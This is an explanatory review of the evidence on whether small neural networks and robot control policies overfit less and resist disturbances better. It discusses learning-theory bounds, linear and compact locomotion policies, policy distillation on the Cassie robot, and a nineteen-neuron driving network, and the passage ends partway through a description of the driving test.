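# Do smaller learned models generalise more robustly and overfit less?

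## The claim, and what it means to overfit or to be robust

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The network multiplies its inputs by some of these numbers, adds others, passes the sums through a simple curve and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches an output. Training automatically searches for parameter values that produce good outputs on a collection of examples. Model size is the number of parameters, which engineers usually fix before training and which ranges from a couple of dozen to many billions. Width (the number of units in a layer) and depth (the number of layers) are related measures, but two networks of the same size can differ in both.

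A network is called a policy if it takes an observation, such as the angle of a pole or a camera image, and outputs the next action for a robot or game character. Engineers often train policies by reinforcement learning, in which the policy receives a numerical reward for its actions and the training algorithm changes the parameters to increase that reward.

A common claim is that compact networks, especially small policies, run faster than large ones, overfit less (learn fewer accidental patterns in their training data) and are more robust (lose less performance when conditions change). *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) credits neural circuit policies, the family that includes a nineteen-neuron driving network, with generalising well and staying robust to disturbances. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues,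 2026) makes the weaker claim that designers can shrink a robot's policy drastically without losing safety or robustness, which does not imply that small policies are better than large ones.

Smaller networks generally make decisions faster because they do less arithmetic, but speed is separate from the quality of those decisions. A layer that connects n inputs to m outputs holds mn weights and needs about mn multiplications. Cao and colleagues timed forty policies on a 128 MHz microcontroller, each with two hidden layers of between 2 and 32 units. As size increased, the time per decision rose from 10 to 259 microseconds and memory use from 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes. Even the slowest policy used under 3% of the time available between two control commands, so on those tasks the extra speed of the smallest networks saved processor time and energy but did not improve control. The speed gain matters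 more when the alternative is a much larger policy. In *TeNet* (2026), policies with 40,000 parameters made over 9,000 decisions per second, while rival policies with 1 to 39 million parameters made 190 to 600.

### Overfitting and the generalisation gap

Training data are the examples that shape the parameters. Test data are examples that the designer holds back and uses only for measurement. In the notation of Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, a trained function h has a training error R̂(h), its average error on the training data, and a risk R(h), its expected error on new data from the same source. The generalisation gap is the difference:

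$$\text{gap}(h) = R(h) - \hat{R}(h)$$

Computing the risk R(h) exactly would take all possible data, so researchers estimate it from the test set. A function overfits when it fits peculiarities of the training data in a way that makes it worse on new data. According to Neal, h overfits relative to another function h′ if h has lower training error but higher risk.

A small gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy) is easily mistaken for a sign of a good model. The invented accuracies below, for a task with two equally common answers, show why.

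| Model | Training | Test | Gap (points) | Test under changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same answer | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Small network | 74% | 72% | 2 | 66% |
| Large network | 99% | 88% | 11 | 79% |

The model that ignores its input has no gap but is useless. The small network has a much smaller gap than the large one, yet it scores 16 points lower on new data. When conditions change, its score falls by 6 points and the large network's by 9, so a researcher who reports only the drop will call the small network more robust, even though it still scores 13 points lower. With fewer or noisier examples, the large network might have the worse test score as well as the larger gap, so the gap alone is not enough to tell which network does better on new data.

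### Natural shift, random noise and deliberate attack

The last column of the table involves a distribution shift, which means that the test conditions differ from the training conditions. Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance under such a shift. A claim of robustness needs to name the kind of change, since a model can be robust to one kind and fragile under another. Natural shift is a change that nobody designed, as when a driving network trained in summer is used in snow. Random noise is an undirected disturbance, such as sensor error or grain in a picture. In a deliberate attack, someone searches for the small change to the input that most reduces the model's performance.

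Robustness to attacks and robustness to noise are mathematically connected. If a network withstands the worst change within some set of allowed changes, it withstands every other change in that set too. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) concludes from this that better resistance to one standard attack provably improves resistance to random noise, though each such guarantee covers only a narrow type of disturbance. For natural shifts, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found little correlation between how far classifiers exceeded the accuracy expected of them on naturally shifted images and how much accuracy they lost to artificial corruptions or attacks. However, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that certain selections of artificial corruptions predict natural robustness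 much better than others.

Cao and colleagues' experiments with a quadrotor, a four-rotor drone, show the same division in hardware. They trained policies in simulation with 5% noise on the sensors and 1% on the motors, then tested them until they had 99% confidence that a policy would fail in at most 1% of simulated scenarios. Some policies were plain networks, and others added a network's correction to a conventional linear controller. The combined design passed the simulated test at all five network sizes, and the plain design at only three or four, depending on the control rate. On the real drone, the chosen combined policies crashed, while the plain networks completed the course. The researchers blame the linear controller, which relied on an inexact model of the drone. Being robust to the simulated noise did not make the combined policies robust to that mismatch.

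### From fewer parameters to better behaviour

The usual argument for small models has four premises, each depending on the one before. A network with fewer parameters can represent fewer functions. It can therefore memorise less of the noise in its training data. So it must learn a simpler rule. A simpler rule is more likely to carry over to new conditions.

Learning theory gives the opening moves a precise form. If a network can represent a finite number |H| of functions and trains on m independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ every one of those functions satisfies

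$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log|H| + \log(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where R is an error rate between 0 and 1. Suppose that each parameter can take 256 values and that there are 100,000 examples. For 1,000 parameters and δ = 0.05 the square root is about 0.17, so a network that errs on 5% of its training examples will err on at most 22% of new ones. For 100,000 parameters the square root is about 1.67. No error rate exceeds 1, so the bound then guarantees nothing. Neal cautions against reading this as a forecast of failure: an upper limit on the error can be very loose, and a rising limit does not show that the error rises.

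The classical reasoning also draws on a decomposition of squared error. Imagine that a researcher collects a training set S many times over and trains a new network h_S on each. Let the true value at some input x be f(x), and let the measured value y equal f(x) plus noise with mean zero and variance σ². The expected squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-h_S(x))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[h_S(x)]-f(x)\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}_S\big[(h_S(x)-\mathbb{E}_S[h_S(x)])^2\big] + \sigma^2$$

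The terms on the right are the squared bias, the variance and the irreducible noise. Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth, and variance is the scatter of the predictions around their average. If the truth is 10 and three networks trained on different samples predict 7, 8 and 9, the average is 8, the squared bias is 4 and the variance is two thirds.

On the classical view, a network with few parameters is too inflexible to fit either the true pattern or the noise closely, so it has high bias and low variance. Adding parameters lowers the bias and raises the variance, and past some point the variance rises faster than the bias falls, so test error increases. In ordinary linear regression with enough data to determine a unique solution, variance does grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Geman and colleagues extended this reasoning to neural networks in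 an influential 1992 paper. Neal objects that the decomposition shows only that the terms add up to the total error, not that lowering one must raise another. He also re-examined the 1992 measurements and found that variance fell among the larger networks, a drop that Geman and colleagues had attributed to training that had not converged.

### Two steps that need evidence

One weak point in the argument that smaller models overfit less is that it infers effective capacity, the range of functions that a network and its training procedure reach in practice, from parameter count. A network with a couple of dozen parameters cannot represent anything very elaborate, but a network with a million parameters will not necessarily fit noise. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls parameter counting a poor proxy for complexity and says that overfitting can be avoided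 either by forbidding complicated functions or by permitting them while preferring simple ones. He gives the example of a fifteenth-order polynomial, which has sixteen coefficients and can fit noise. With a penalty that grows with the order of each term, it uses the higher-order terms only when they are needed to fit the data. Across 100 repeated fits, the penalised polynomial did as well as or better than both a second-order polynomial and an unpenalised fifteenth-order one, regardless of the amount of data and the complexity of the true curve.

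The same idea lets us replace log|H| in the bound with log(1/P(h)), where P(h) is a weight assigned to each function h before seeing the data and the weights sum to at most one. The guarantee then depends on the function that training found, not on how many others the network could have represented. Simple functions can be given high weights, so even a very large network gets a strong guarantee if it learns a simple function, meaning that its trained parameters compress into a small file.

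Whether large networks do end on simple functions is an empirical matter. Wilson cites measurements of effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the data pin down:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha}$$

Each λ measures how sharply the training loss curves in one direction, and α is a constant that sets how much curvature counts. In those measurements, larger networks had fewer effective parameters after training than smaller ones. This fits double descent, the finding that test error can fall, rise and then fall again as a network grows. Wilson calls why size should strengthen the preference for simplicity a "fascinating open question".

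The other weak point is the step from simplicity to robustness under shift. The two bounds and the decomposition cover only new data from the same source as the training data. Simplicity can even make a model less robust. If every boat in the training pictures floats on blue water, "blue means boat" is a simpler rule than one about hulls, but it fails on a boat in a dry dock. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested the preference for simple functions directly. They used an outer training loop to redesign the curve inside each unit to improve performance on held-out data, across more than twenty datasets. On image classification, the redesigned curves gained almost nothing over standard ones. They gained more on regression tasks and many tabular datasets, and the better networks computed more complex functions. In cases of shortcut learning,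 where a misleading cue like the blue water is available, different curves steered training towards different features of the image. The study varied the curves and not the number of parameters, so its result counts against the premise that simpler functions are safer but doesn't show which model size is better.

Experiments on Cassie, a two-legged robot, also found overfitting without much loss of robustness. *Iterative Reinforcement Learning Based Design of Dynamic Locomotion Skills for Cassie* (2019) describes large networks trained to copy an existing policy from only 600 samples. Their error on held-out samples was orders of magnitude above their training error, yet the resulting policy was about as robust as the original. Small networks trained from scratch by reinforcement learning learned slowly and gave policies that were less robust to noise, whereas a small network trained to copy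 a large one kept its robustness. How a small network is trained evidently matters as well as its size. *Interpreting Neural Policies* reports that removing 95% of a large network's weights is possible, but can leave the network more susceptible to disturbances.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair test of size changes the number of parameters and as little else as possible. Architecture is the easiest difference to overlook. In *Efficiently Learning Small Policies for Locomotion and Manipulation* (2022), a 1,030-parameter policy with hidden layers of 16, 8, 32 and 8 units did significantly better than a larger one with hidden layers of 40 and 20 units. This comparison alone can't show whether the smaller size or the different architecture explains the result.

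The networks also need the same data, which in reinforcement learning means the same number of interactions with the environment. *User-Conditioned Neural Control Policies for Mobile Robotics* (2022) kept that number constant for a racing task and averaged results over three policies per size. Networks that were too small lacked expressiveness, and lap times rose again for the largest ones. The researchers attribute that rise to larger networks being harder to train. This result applies to a fixed training budget and is not evidence of overfitting.

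A small network can seem unable to learn a task if training stops too early. *NFQ2.0* (2025) describes a network with two layers of 20 units that learned to swing up and balance a pole on a cart, with all other settings unchanged from a larger network. It made little progress for about 200 episodes, then learned to balance the pole well in fewer than ten. Its final performance was similar to that of the larger networks. An experimenter who stopped before this improvement would have concluded that the network couldn't do the task. The delay is uncertain because there were only two runs.

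Using identical settings for every model size can also be unfair, since settings chosen for one size may work poorly for another. Neal compared networks with one hidden layer of varying width. He ran his small-data experiment both with learning rates (the size of each training step) tuned for each width and with a single rate for all. He trained 50 networks per width on resampled data and generally kept training them long after they fitted the training set perfectly.

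The training algorithm can favour one size of model. *Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization* (2018) expects evolution strategies, which try random changes to the parameters and move towards those that score well, to be more robust with fewer parameters, meaning that the search is more robust, not necessarily the policy it finds. Cao and colleagues used such a method on their quadrotor. The very smallest plain networks failed verification, but among the policies that passed, larger networks tended to have a smaller verified region of safe starting states. They attribute the smaller regions to the method's difficulty in estimating which way to move when there are many parameters, so another training method might rank the same networks differently.

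## Linear and very small controllers for simulated robots

Much of the evidence for small policies comes from a handful of simulated robots in the locomotion tasks of OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. These tasks run on the MuJoCo physics simulator, and policies earn reward mainly for moving forward. The robots include a hopper, a two-legged walker, a half-cheetah, a four-legged ant, a swimmer and a humanoid. By 2017 most published results on these tasks used multilayer networks. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) asked whether such networks were necessary.

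### Linear policies on the standard tasks

They trained two simpler kinds of policy. A linear policy multiplies the observations s by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and draws its action from a normal distribution around the result:

$$a \sim \mathcal{N}(Ws + b,\ \sigma)$$

The hopper has 11 observations and 3 joints, so its linear policy has 33 weights and 3 offsets, plus the noise scale σ. Linear policies can be much larger. The humanoid has 376 observations and 17 actions, so its linear policy has about 6,400 parameters.

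The other kind, a radial-basis or RBF policy, first passes the observations through fixed random sine functions:

$$y_i = \sin\left(\frac{\sum_j P_{ij}s_j}{\nu} + \phi_i\right)$$

It then applies a linear policy to the outputs y. P and φ are random, ν sets how quickly the sines vary, and training adjusts only the linear policy. This is equivalent to a two-layer network with its lower layer frozen.

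The final scores below use each simple policy's average action, without the random noise it needs for exploration. The network scores are earlier public results.

| Task | Linear | RBF | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

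The RBF policy beat the network on five of the six tasks, and the linear policy was never more than 14% behind. The networks had a different, though related, training algorithm, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

Rajeswaran and colleagues also report that linear policies trained almost 20 times faster than networks, which they attribute to orders of magnitude fewer parameters. They counted the episodes each type of policy needed to reach 90% of the linear policy's final training score. The linear policy needed fewer than the network on only three tasks: the swimmer, where the network never reached that score; the ant (39,240 against 73,500); and the humanoid (79,800 against 87,000). On the walker, the linear policy needed 36,840 episodes and the network 14,250. Most of the speed-up must therefore come from less computation rather than fewer episodes. That helps in a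 fast simulator, but much less on a physical robot that has to perform every trial.

### Pushes, turns and more varied training

The standard tasks start each robot close to a good posture and usually end the episode when it falls, so training covers a narrow range of situations. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that their walker walked very well from an upright start, but a small disturbance made it fall and it could not get up. The swimmer could not turn back when they changed its heading. According to the published abstract of their paper, *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, multilayer networks were no more robust than the linear or RBF policies under standard training, and all three were "remarkably brittle".

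The researchers then varied the training conditions. The walker began some episodes lying on the ground, and swimmers and ants started with random headings. The researchers also removed the rule that ended an episode after a fall, adjusted the rewards, and made some robots heavier or weaker. To test the policies, they pushed the hopper and walker for half a second, or turned the swimmer by up to 90 degrees, and measured how far each robot travelled. Training included no pushes, so any resistance to them had to come from the states the robot had visited. Policies trained from varied starting states did best. The RBF policy also appeared more robust than the others in these tests.

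On the modified walker task, extra capacity helped. An RBF policy with 500 sine features scored highest, followed by the multilayer network. The linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient. On the standard walker task, where the robot only had to keep up a gait it had already started, the linear policy had been nearly as good as the network.

In these experiments, very simple policies matched neural networks on tasks that many researchers had thought complex, which shows that small policies can be enough. The experiments do not show greater robustness, because after the same standard training, small policies lost at least as much performance as large ones under the same disturbances. The clearest improvement came from changing the starting states. The researchers say that the benchmark tasks are too limited to settle which architecture is best for control.

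### Policies with a few hundred parameters

In *Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization*, Choromanski and colleagues claim that networks with fewer than 300 parameters can solve most of the Gym robotics tasks, with up to 13 times fewer parameters than earlier work on evolution strategies had used. They also claim that these networks train and make decisions faster. They do not claim that the finished policies overfit less or withstand disturbances better.

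Their networks use fewer parameters by sharing weights between connections. An ordinary layer has a separate weight for each connection, but their layers arrange the weights in a Toeplitz matrix, in which all entries on the same diagonal are equal. A layer connecting 41 units to 41 others then needs 81 distinct weights instead of 1,681. This structure also allows faster multiplication using the fast Fourier transform, so computation grows roughly in proportion to the layer's width rather than its square. On ten of the twelve tasks the compact policies had between 246 and 273 parameters. The ant's had 362 and the humanoid's 636, though a variant of the method used fewer for both. The researchers count ten tasks as solved, all except the humanoid and a throwing task.

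They also trained ordinary networks with two layers of 32 units, which had 1,184 to 13,664 parameters. When both types used the same kind of random search directions, the compact policies earned more reward on ten of the twelve tasks. On the walker, the compact policy scored 9,757 and the ordinary network scored 457.

This large gap comes more from the search method than from what the networks can represent. An ordinary layer can represent anything that a Toeplitz layer of the same width can, so ordinary networks with 41 units per layer can produce policies at least as good as the compact ones. Earlier researchers had also trained larger networks successfully with evolution strategies, using thousands of parallel workers and a heuristic that Choromanski and colleagues left out. The number of steps such methods need typically grows in proportion to the number of parameters. With 253 parameters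 and better-chosen search directions, Choromanski and colleagues solved the swimmer task using 167 trial runs per update, compared with 4,864 in the earlier work.

In *Efficiently Learning Small Policies for Locomotion and Manipulation*, Hegde and Sukhatme used more conventional reinforcement learning to look for small policies. They trained one large network, a graph hyper network, to output a policy's weights from a description of its architecture. This let them train 4,680 architectures together, with one to four hidden layers of 4 to 512 units each. For each task, they looked for the smallest architecture that reached 80% or 90% of the best reward.

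Their headline result is that policies about 100 times smaller than usual reached 80 to 90% of the larger networks' performance. The reduction varied widely by task. These are some of the policies that they chose at the 90% level, next to a standard network with two layers of 256 units:

| Task | Small policy | Result | Standard policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (reward) | 187 parameters | 3,335 | 69,635 parameters | 3,360 |
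| Walker (reward) | 658 | 3,826 | 71,942 | 4,517 |
| Humanoid (reward) | 3,721 | 5,371 | 166,673 | 6,034 |
| Arm reaches a point (success) | 132 | 100% | 70,404 | 100% |
| Arm slides a puck (success) | 8,692 | 74% | 74,244 | 86% |

How far a designer can shrink a policy evidently depends on the task. The reaching policy was over 500 times smaller than the standard one, but the puck-sliding policy was less than nine times smaller and still did worse.

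Hegde and Sukhatme trained four half-cheetah networks separately, five times each. One with 1,030 parameters beat a policy with 1,666, but the largest of the four, with 56,116, performed best. The smaller policy's win is therefore not evidence that fewer parameters are better in general.

They chose among architectures using the lossless memory dimension, which is the largest number of randomly placed data points for which a network can reproduce every possible labelling. On the hopper, they found no significant correlation between parameter count and reward across architectures, but reward peaked once this dimension passed a threshold. Choosing by this dimension gave policies between zero and six percentage points closer to the best available one than choosing the largest network that fitted a given limit. The dimension doesn't explain their half-cheetah example, because their formula depends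 mostly on the width of the first layer and so ranks the network with layers of 40 and 20 units above the 1,030-parameter network that beat it. They tested no policy under disturbance, so the study provides no evidence about robustness.

### Whether a small policy exists, and whether training finds it

A small network trained from scratch may fail because no network of its size can represent a good policy, or because training did not find one. These problems need different remedies, and the work on the Cassie robot helps to tell them apart.

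In *Iterative Reinforcement Learning Based Design of Dynamic Locomotion Skills for Cassie*, Xie and colleagues first trained networks of three sizes by reinforcement learning. Those with two layers of 64 or 32 units learned much more slowly than one with two layers of 256, and their rewards varied more. The researchers took this variation as a sign that the small policies were not robust to noise, but it is weaker evidence than a separate test with known disturbances would be.

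They then trained small networks to copy a successful large policy, and this time they tested disturbances. To gather examples, they ran the large policy with random noise in its actions, which pushed the robot away from its regular gait. At each state they recorded the action the policy would have taken without noise. The examples therefore showed how to recover from errors as well as how to step normally. The table gives total reward over 400 control steps. The copies learned from 600 examples unless the table gives another number. Each push was 50 newtons for 0.2 seconds, repeated every three seconds.

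| Policy | Undisturbed | Noisy actions | Pelvis 20% heavier | Pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original large policy | 395 | 390 | 378 | 367 |
| Copy, two layers of 16 units | 394 | 389 | 375 | 364 |
| Same, from 300 examples | 393 | 367 | 350 | 346 |
| Copy, two layers of 512 units | 394 | 389 | 372 | 352 |
| Copy, two layers of 8 units | 93 | 72 | 61 | 81 |
| Copy, two layers of 16 units, examples gathered without noise | 66 | 51 | 66 | 67 |

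The copy with two layers of 16 units matched the original under every disturbance. A network that small could therefore do the task, although much larger networks had struggled when they learned from reward alone. The copy with 8 units per layer failed even when undisturbed, which suggests a lower limit on size for this task and method. The 512-unit copy scored slightly worse than the 16-unit copy under pushes, but its scores varied by about 19 points between runs, so the table doesn't show that the smaller copy was more robust.

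The 16-unit policy also worked on the real robot, stepping in place with the same shaky pelvis as in simulation. Compression did slow the robot in a later, more demanding test. Xie and colleagues trained a policy to walk at a range of speeds, and it reached 1.14 metres per second on a treadmill, but only 0.8 after they compressed it to two layers of 64 units.

Hegde and Sukhatme had much less success with copying. Their small architectures did consistently poorly when trained to imitate the standard networks. They scored 1,175 on the hopper, where the original scored 3,360, and succeeded at picking up and placing an object 4% of the time, compared with 93% for the original. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same small architectures gave 3,468 and 98%, so direct training worked better than copying, the reverse of what happened on Cassie. How the examples were collected may explain part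 of the difference, since Cassie's 16-unit copy also failed when its examples came from undisturbed walking. On a task where the arm pushes an object, direct training of the small network succeeded only 31% of the time, while the hyper network produced weights for the same architecture that succeeded 81% of the time. A small network's failure under one training method is therefore poor evidence that the network is too small. The same problem arises when researchers remove weights from trained image classifiers.

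### Tests of size under disturbance

The best evidence for small policies comes from Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They compared policies with two layers of 64 units, a common default, to policies with two layers of 16. For the walker, the smaller policies had about 660 parameters and the larger ones 5,700. On each of five tasks, they trained twelve policies of each size in simulations without added noise. They then tested the policies with noise added to the observations, the actions or physical properties such as wind, or with properties such as mass and friction changed for a whole trial. Each policy's score combined its returns across a range of disturbance strengths.

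With the standard training algorithm, the 16-unit policies had a higher average score than the larger ones in all twenty combinations of task and disturbance. The difference was substantial on the hopper, where they averaged 937 under observation noise and the larger policies averaged 593, but many other differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. On the walker under observation noise, the 16-unit policies averaged 1,244 and the larger ones 966, but scores for each type varied by more than 300 between runs. The twenty results are also not independent, because the researchers tested the same trained policies under all four kinds of disturbance. When they repeated the comparison with a policy that combines a linear part with a network, the smaller version did better in seventeen of the twenty combinations.

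Overfitting probably contributed to this pattern. As training on the walker continued, returns in the training environment kept rising while scores under disturbance began to fall. Zhao and colleagues also compared seven variants of the method, and in eighteen of the twenty combinations the variants with higher training returns tended to score lower under disturbance. The 64-unit policies also improved without being made smaller when the researchers added a reward for keeping actions varied, a form of regularisation. With this reward, the 64-unit policies beat the plain 16-unit policies in nine of the twenty combinations, and on the walker under action noise they scored 2,844, compared with 1,182.

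*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite result. Its method, ERNIE, trains several cooperating policies for tasks such as traffic-light control. ERNIE searches for the small change in an observation that most alters a policy's action and penalises the policy for that alteration. This pushes the policy to be smooth, meaning that similar observations lead to similar actions.

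Part of their argument for smoothness is a bound on the harm that wrong observations can do. Let V(s) be the total future reward that a policy expects from state s, with each later step counting for less by a factor γ, and let Ṽ(s) be the same quantity when every observation is off by at most ε. If no single reward exceeds 1 in size, then

$$|V(s)-\tilde V(s)| \le \frac{2L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

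Here L measures how sharply the policy's choice of action can change as the observation changes. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the largest possible total is 10, and a policy with L = 1 can lose at most 2 units. With L = 5 the bound is 10, which is close to useless. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so a small policy gets a better guarantee only if it is also smoother.

Bukharin and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide network can approximate a smooth target closely while staying smooth itself. The proof does not show that narrow networks must fail. They tested the effect of width by training policies with 32, 64, 128 and 256 hidden units, tuning the smoothness penalty for each so that all four did about equally well under mild changes. When the test environment differed more from the training one, the 32- and 64-unit policies lost significantly more performance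 than the 128- and 256-unit ones. Increasing the width from 128 to 256 units made little difference.

These two studies report opposite effects of network width over overlapping ranges, but they trained their policies differently. Zhao and colleagues' plain policies had no penalty to discourage overfitting, so a smaller network may have helped to limit it. In the ERNIE experiment, every policy already had a penalty that encouraged smoothness, and a wider network may have made it easier for a policy to be both smooth and accurate. This explanation fits the improvement that regularisation brought to Zhao and colleagues' 64-unit policies, but it remains a conjecture because neither study varied width both with and without the same penalty. The tasks also differed, as Zhao and colleagues trained single robots and Bukharin and colleagues trained groups of agents.

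### Decision time, control rate and memory

A policy has to produce each action before the robot needs it. The time allowed, called the latency budget, can be generous even for a robot that has to balance. On Cassie, the neural network chose new target angles for the joints every 30 milliseconds, and a separate conventional controller adjusted the joints every 0.5 milliseconds to follow them. The network ran on a second on-board computer with ordinary software, and Xie and colleagues estimate that the link between the two computers added 1 to 2 milliseconds of delay.

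The slowest of the large rival policies in *TeNet* took about 5 milliseconds per decision, well within Cassie's 30-millisecond limit. At 2,000 decisions a second, each decision could take at most half a millisecond. All of the large rival policies would be too slow, while the small *TeNet* policies and the ones that Cao and colleagues timed would be fast enough. This comparison is rough because the hardware differed. Small policies therefore have a speed advantage when the network runs the fast control loop or when the processor is weak. If the network only sets targets for a fast conventional controller, a smaller network may not visibly improve control.

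Deciding more often does not always make a controller more robust. Xie and colleagues suggest that their policies coped with disturbances partly because of the low control rate and partly because of the noise in training, but they did not test this by changing the rate. Parameter count is also an imperfect guide to decision time, because a network that applies the same weights repeatedly, as recursive puzzle solvers do, needs more computation than a network of the same size that applies them once.

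Memory is a firmer constraint on small machines. The Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized drone, has 192 kilobytes of working memory, according to Hegde and Sukhatme. At four bytes per parameter, a standard policy with 70,000 parameters takes up 280 kilobytes and would not fit, while one with 1,790 parameters, the size they found for the half-cheetah, needs about 7 kilobytes. Finding such a small policy took more computation. Their hyper network was much larger than the policies it produced, and total training time rose about fivefold, although the number of interactions with the simulator stayed about the same.

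## A nineteen-neuron driving network and its successors on drones

The simulated robots' policies received at most a few hundred measurements at a time, such as joint angles and speeds. A policy that drives from a camera receives tens of thousands of brightness values, many of them irrelevant to steering. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy*, built a camera-based driving system whose control network has only nineteen neurons. They claim that it generalises better and is more robust than networks orders of magnitude larger. The work grew out of Hasani's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020), which describes the design and tests in detail.

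### From camera image to steering command

A neural circuit policy (NCP) has two parts, trained together on recordings of human driving. The front end is a convolutional network, which applies the same small grids of weights at every position in the image and so detects features such as edges wherever they occur. Five convolutional layers and a small linear step reduce an image of 200 by 78 pixels in three colours (46,800 values) to 32 features. The second part, the control network, turns these features into the curvature of the path the car should follow, and ordinary software converts the curvature into a steering-wheel angle.

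The control network borrows its layout from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons. The worm's circuits typically pass signals from sensory neurons through interneurons and command neurons to motor neurons. The NCP has the same four layers. The 32 features act as the sensory neurons, and the nineteen neurons fill the other three layers. A program wires them together by these rules:

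1. Each sensory neuron connects to a few interneurons, which the program picks at random, and each interneuron connects to a few command neurons in the same way.
2. Any neuron that still has no incoming connection receives about as many as the average neuron in its layer.
3. Command neurons also connect to randomly chosen command neurons. These loops let the network keep a trace of earlier images.
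4. Randomly chosen command neurons connect to the motor neuron.

Each connection, or synapse, is equally likely to be excitatory or inhibitory. The network takes its layer order and the loops among its command neurons from the worm, but its individual neurons are connected at random. The finished network has 253 synapses.

In place of ordinary units, the NCP uses liquid time-constant neurons, whose state changes continuously, much as the voltage of a biological neuron does:

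$$C_i\frac{dx_i}{dt} = g_i\,(x_{\text{leak},i}-x_i) + \sum_j w_{ij}\,\sigma\big(\gamma_{ij}(x_j-\mu_{ij})\big)\,(E_{ij}-x_i)$$

Here x_i is the state of the receiving neuron, and x_j is the state of a neuron or feature that sends it a signal. The larger the capacitance C_i, the more slowly x_i changes. Without input, x_i drifts back to a resting value x_leak,i, and the leak conductance g_i sets the strength of that pull. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It opens the synapse as x_j rises past the midpoint μ_ij, and does so more abruptly when the steepness γ_ij is larger. The weight w_ij is the strength of the fully open synapse. An open synapse pulls x_i towards E_ij, which is high for an excitatory synapse and low for an inhibitory one.

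The word "liquid" refers to the neuron's time constant, the time that x_i needs to cover about 63% of the distance to its target if the inputs hold still:

$$\tau_i=\frac{C_i}{g_i+\sum_j w_{ij}\,\sigma\big(\gamma_{ij}(x_j-\mu_{ij})\big)}$$

The inputs appear in the denominator, so they change the neuron's speed as well as its target. For example, suppose a neuron has C = 1, g = 0.5, a resting value of 0, and one synapse with w = 1.5 and E = 1. While the synapse is closed, the time constant is 2 and the neuron settles towards 0. When the synapse opens fully, the time constant falls to 0.5 and the target rises to 0.75, so the neuron reacts four times as fast.

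A computer has to solve the equation in small steps of length Δ, six for each camera image. With s_ij as shorthand for the term w_ijσ(γ_ij(x_j − μ_ij)), each step is

$$x_i(t+\Delta)=\frac{(C_i/\Delta)\,x_i(t)+g_i\,x_{\text{leak},i}+\sum_j s_{ij}E_{ij}}{C_i/\Delta+g_i+\sum_j s_{ij}}$$

If the capacitance, conductance and weights are positive, the new state is a weighted average of the old state, the resting value and the E values, so it stays within the range of those values whatever the image. The conventional recurrent networks in Hasani's comparison have no built-in limit, so he clipped their states to between −5 and 5 to stop them from growing indefinitely during a drive. This difference in stability comes from the equation and does not depend on the number of neurons.

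### Counting the whole system

Hasani compared the NCP with two other recurrent networks, which carry a state from one image to the next. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) has learned gates that store, keep and clear information. A continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN) follows differential equations, as the NCP does, but has simpler synapses. Each had 64 units and the same convolutional front end as the NCP. The third network he compared it with was purely convolutional and steered from the latest image alone.

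| System | Parameters in front end | Parameters in control network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCP, 19 neurons | 79,420 | 1,065 | 80,485 |
| CT-RNN, 64 units | 79,420 | 6,273 | 85,693 |
| LSTM, 64 units | 79,420 | 24,897 | 104,317 |
| Convolutional network | not separate | not separate | 5,068,900 |

The nineteen neurons hold 1.3% of the NCP system's parameters. The LSTM's control network is 23 times larger than the NCP's, but the complete LSTM system is only 30% larger, and the complete CT-RNN system only 6% larger. If these systems overfit to details of the images, such as particular trees beside the road, a likely place is the front end, which is the same size in all of them.

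The purely convolutional network is much larger. A news report on the work (Yuan, 2020) put the ratio at 63 to 1, which agrees with the totals in the table. But based on the layer sizes Hasani lists, about 4.9 million of the convolutional network's parameters are in a single layer, where each of 1,000 units has a separate weight for every output of the last convolution. Yuan also describes the NCP's control network as 970 times sparser than the LSTM's and 241 times sparser than the CT-RNN's, but Hasani's synapse counts give ratios of about 97 and 24.

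### Driving with noise in the images

The researchers ran the real-car test on a private road system. No network they had trained on public roads generalised well to its narrower, unmarked lanes, so they recorded 94 minutes of human driving there and trained new networks on that. The test therefore measures how well each network handles random noise on a road it has learned, and gives little evidence about unfamiliar roads.

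Each network steered the car, a Toyota Prius, around the track at a constant 4.47 metres per second. It drove five laps with clean images, then two laps at each of three noise levels, with random values added to every pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the noise had a variance of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, so it typically shifted a pixel by a third to a half of the range. Every network received the same noise pattern. When the car left the road, a person steered it back and counted a crash.

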